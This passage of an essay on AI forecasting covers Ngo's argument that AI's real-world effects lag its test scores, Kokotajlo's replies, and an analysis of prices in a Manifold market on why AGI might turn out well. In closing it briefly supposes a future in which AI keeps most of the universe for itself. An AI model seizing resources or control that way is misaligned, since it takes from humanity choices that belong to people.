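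People are also more likely to remember forecasters whose predictions held up. Alexander and Collier wrote about Kokotajlo's 2021 story because it did well. Kokotajlo says a few people at OpenAI and Anthropic wrongly expected human-level AI by now, though he thinks far more people erred by dismissing it as science fiction.

### Capabilities and their effects

Ngo accepts that AI has improved far faster than almost anyone predicted, but he is surprised by how little the world has changed as a result. In his criticism of *AI 2040*, he imagines showing today's AI test scores to people from ten or twenty years ago. He thinks they would have expected AI with those scores to have enormous political power, to have made far-reaching scientific discoveries, or at least to have destroyed a large share of office jobs. He concludes that anyone who predicts a sudden leap in AI's power should explain why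 its effects won't fall short of expectations again over the next ten years.

He offers a few possible explanations. Large models may rely on memory more than people do, so that high test scores overstate how well they will handle anything new. Or weak links in the process of putting AI to work may each hold up the rest. His own median forecast is that in ten to twenty years, control over AI will matter about as much as control over the American or Chinese military does today. That would still be an extremely fast change, but governments would have time to react.

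Kokotajlo replied that he has made more predictions about AI's effects than almost anyone, and that he has erred in both directions. He overestimated AI persuasion, but AI companies' revenue and AI's contribution to growth have both exceeded his forecasts in *AI 2027*. He also objected to what Ngo counts as an effect. He said companies already use AI to speed up AI research, which may be the most important effect, and that this is happening faster than nearly everyone expected.

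Another commenter doubted that people in the past would have been so surprised. If told that AI could do three-hour programming tasks with 80% reliability, they might well have predicted something like the present revenue from coding. The commenter thought people were wrong about exams because they didn't realise how easy it would be to build a system that does well on short, self-contained problems and little else. Ngo answered that a system that does well on nearly every language and vision test from ten years ago isn't narrow in the sense people would have meant then. He said they had failed to imagine AI that is so general and still so far from taking over, and asked why the same shouldn't be true for another decade.

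This seems a good question for forecasts in which AI gains power by spreading through the economy. It works less well against *AI 2027*, where the decisive changes happen inside one company that doesn't have to wait for customers, hospitals or courts. If Ngo is right about the weak links, we should ask whether AI research has them too. A company whose programmers work thirty times as fast might still have to wait for chips, experimental results or good ideas.

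The delay between AI capabilities and their effects can also make a forecast of outcomes look too pessimistic before anyone knows whether it is. If effects lag ten years behind capabilities, a prediction of trouble from the AI of 2026 will seem wrong until 2036.

### A price on the unlisted route

At least one prediction market puts a probability on AI turning out well for a reason nobody has thought of. In Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, traders bet on what the reason will be. Yudkowsky wrote fifteen possible answers, from A to O, and there is also an option for "something wonderful" that none of the others describes well. That option traded at 8% in copies of the page from December 2025 and March 2026, and at 16% in a copy from February.

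The 8% price is the chance that a good outcome, if there is one, comes by an unlisted route. A trader who agrees with that price and thinks there is a 30% chance that things go well puts the chance of both at 2.4%. Leaving out the unlisted route would lower the trader's total chance of a good outcome to 27.6%. At a price of 16%, the unlisted route would have a 4.8% chance, still much less than the routes people can describe.

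One option, a new kind of AI that is much easier to align than today's, stood at 9% when the unlisted route was at 8%. Four options in which fairly ordinary methods are enough, such as training a model to be kind or having AI do the alignment research, totaled 53%. So traders mostly agree with Karnofsky that if AI goes well, it will not have required a great surprise.

Yudkowsky warned on the market page that people give an outcome more probability when it is divided into many parts. He included an option mocking this effect, and it traded at 3%. Since a joke option can trade that high, the 8% price of an unlisted route is not a precise measure of its probability. A parallel version of the market lets users submit their own answers, and in July 2025 the top two, at 15% and 14%, promoted one trader's project.

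Manifold also uses play money, and a market about the fate of humanity may not settle for decades, so traders have little reason to correct a bad price. The definition of "okay" is also demanding, since the outcome must achieve at least 20% of the greatest value that was possible, and nobody now alive may be killed or suffer another awful fate. One commenter on *Manifold: If okay AGI, why?*, a LessWrong discussion of the market, asked why 20% is okay and 0.00002% isn't, when even a tiny share of the galaxy would be more than anyone can picture. A future in which AI kept most of the universe for itself and left people safe and rich on Earth would not count as okay, though most people living in it would probably say things had gone fine.
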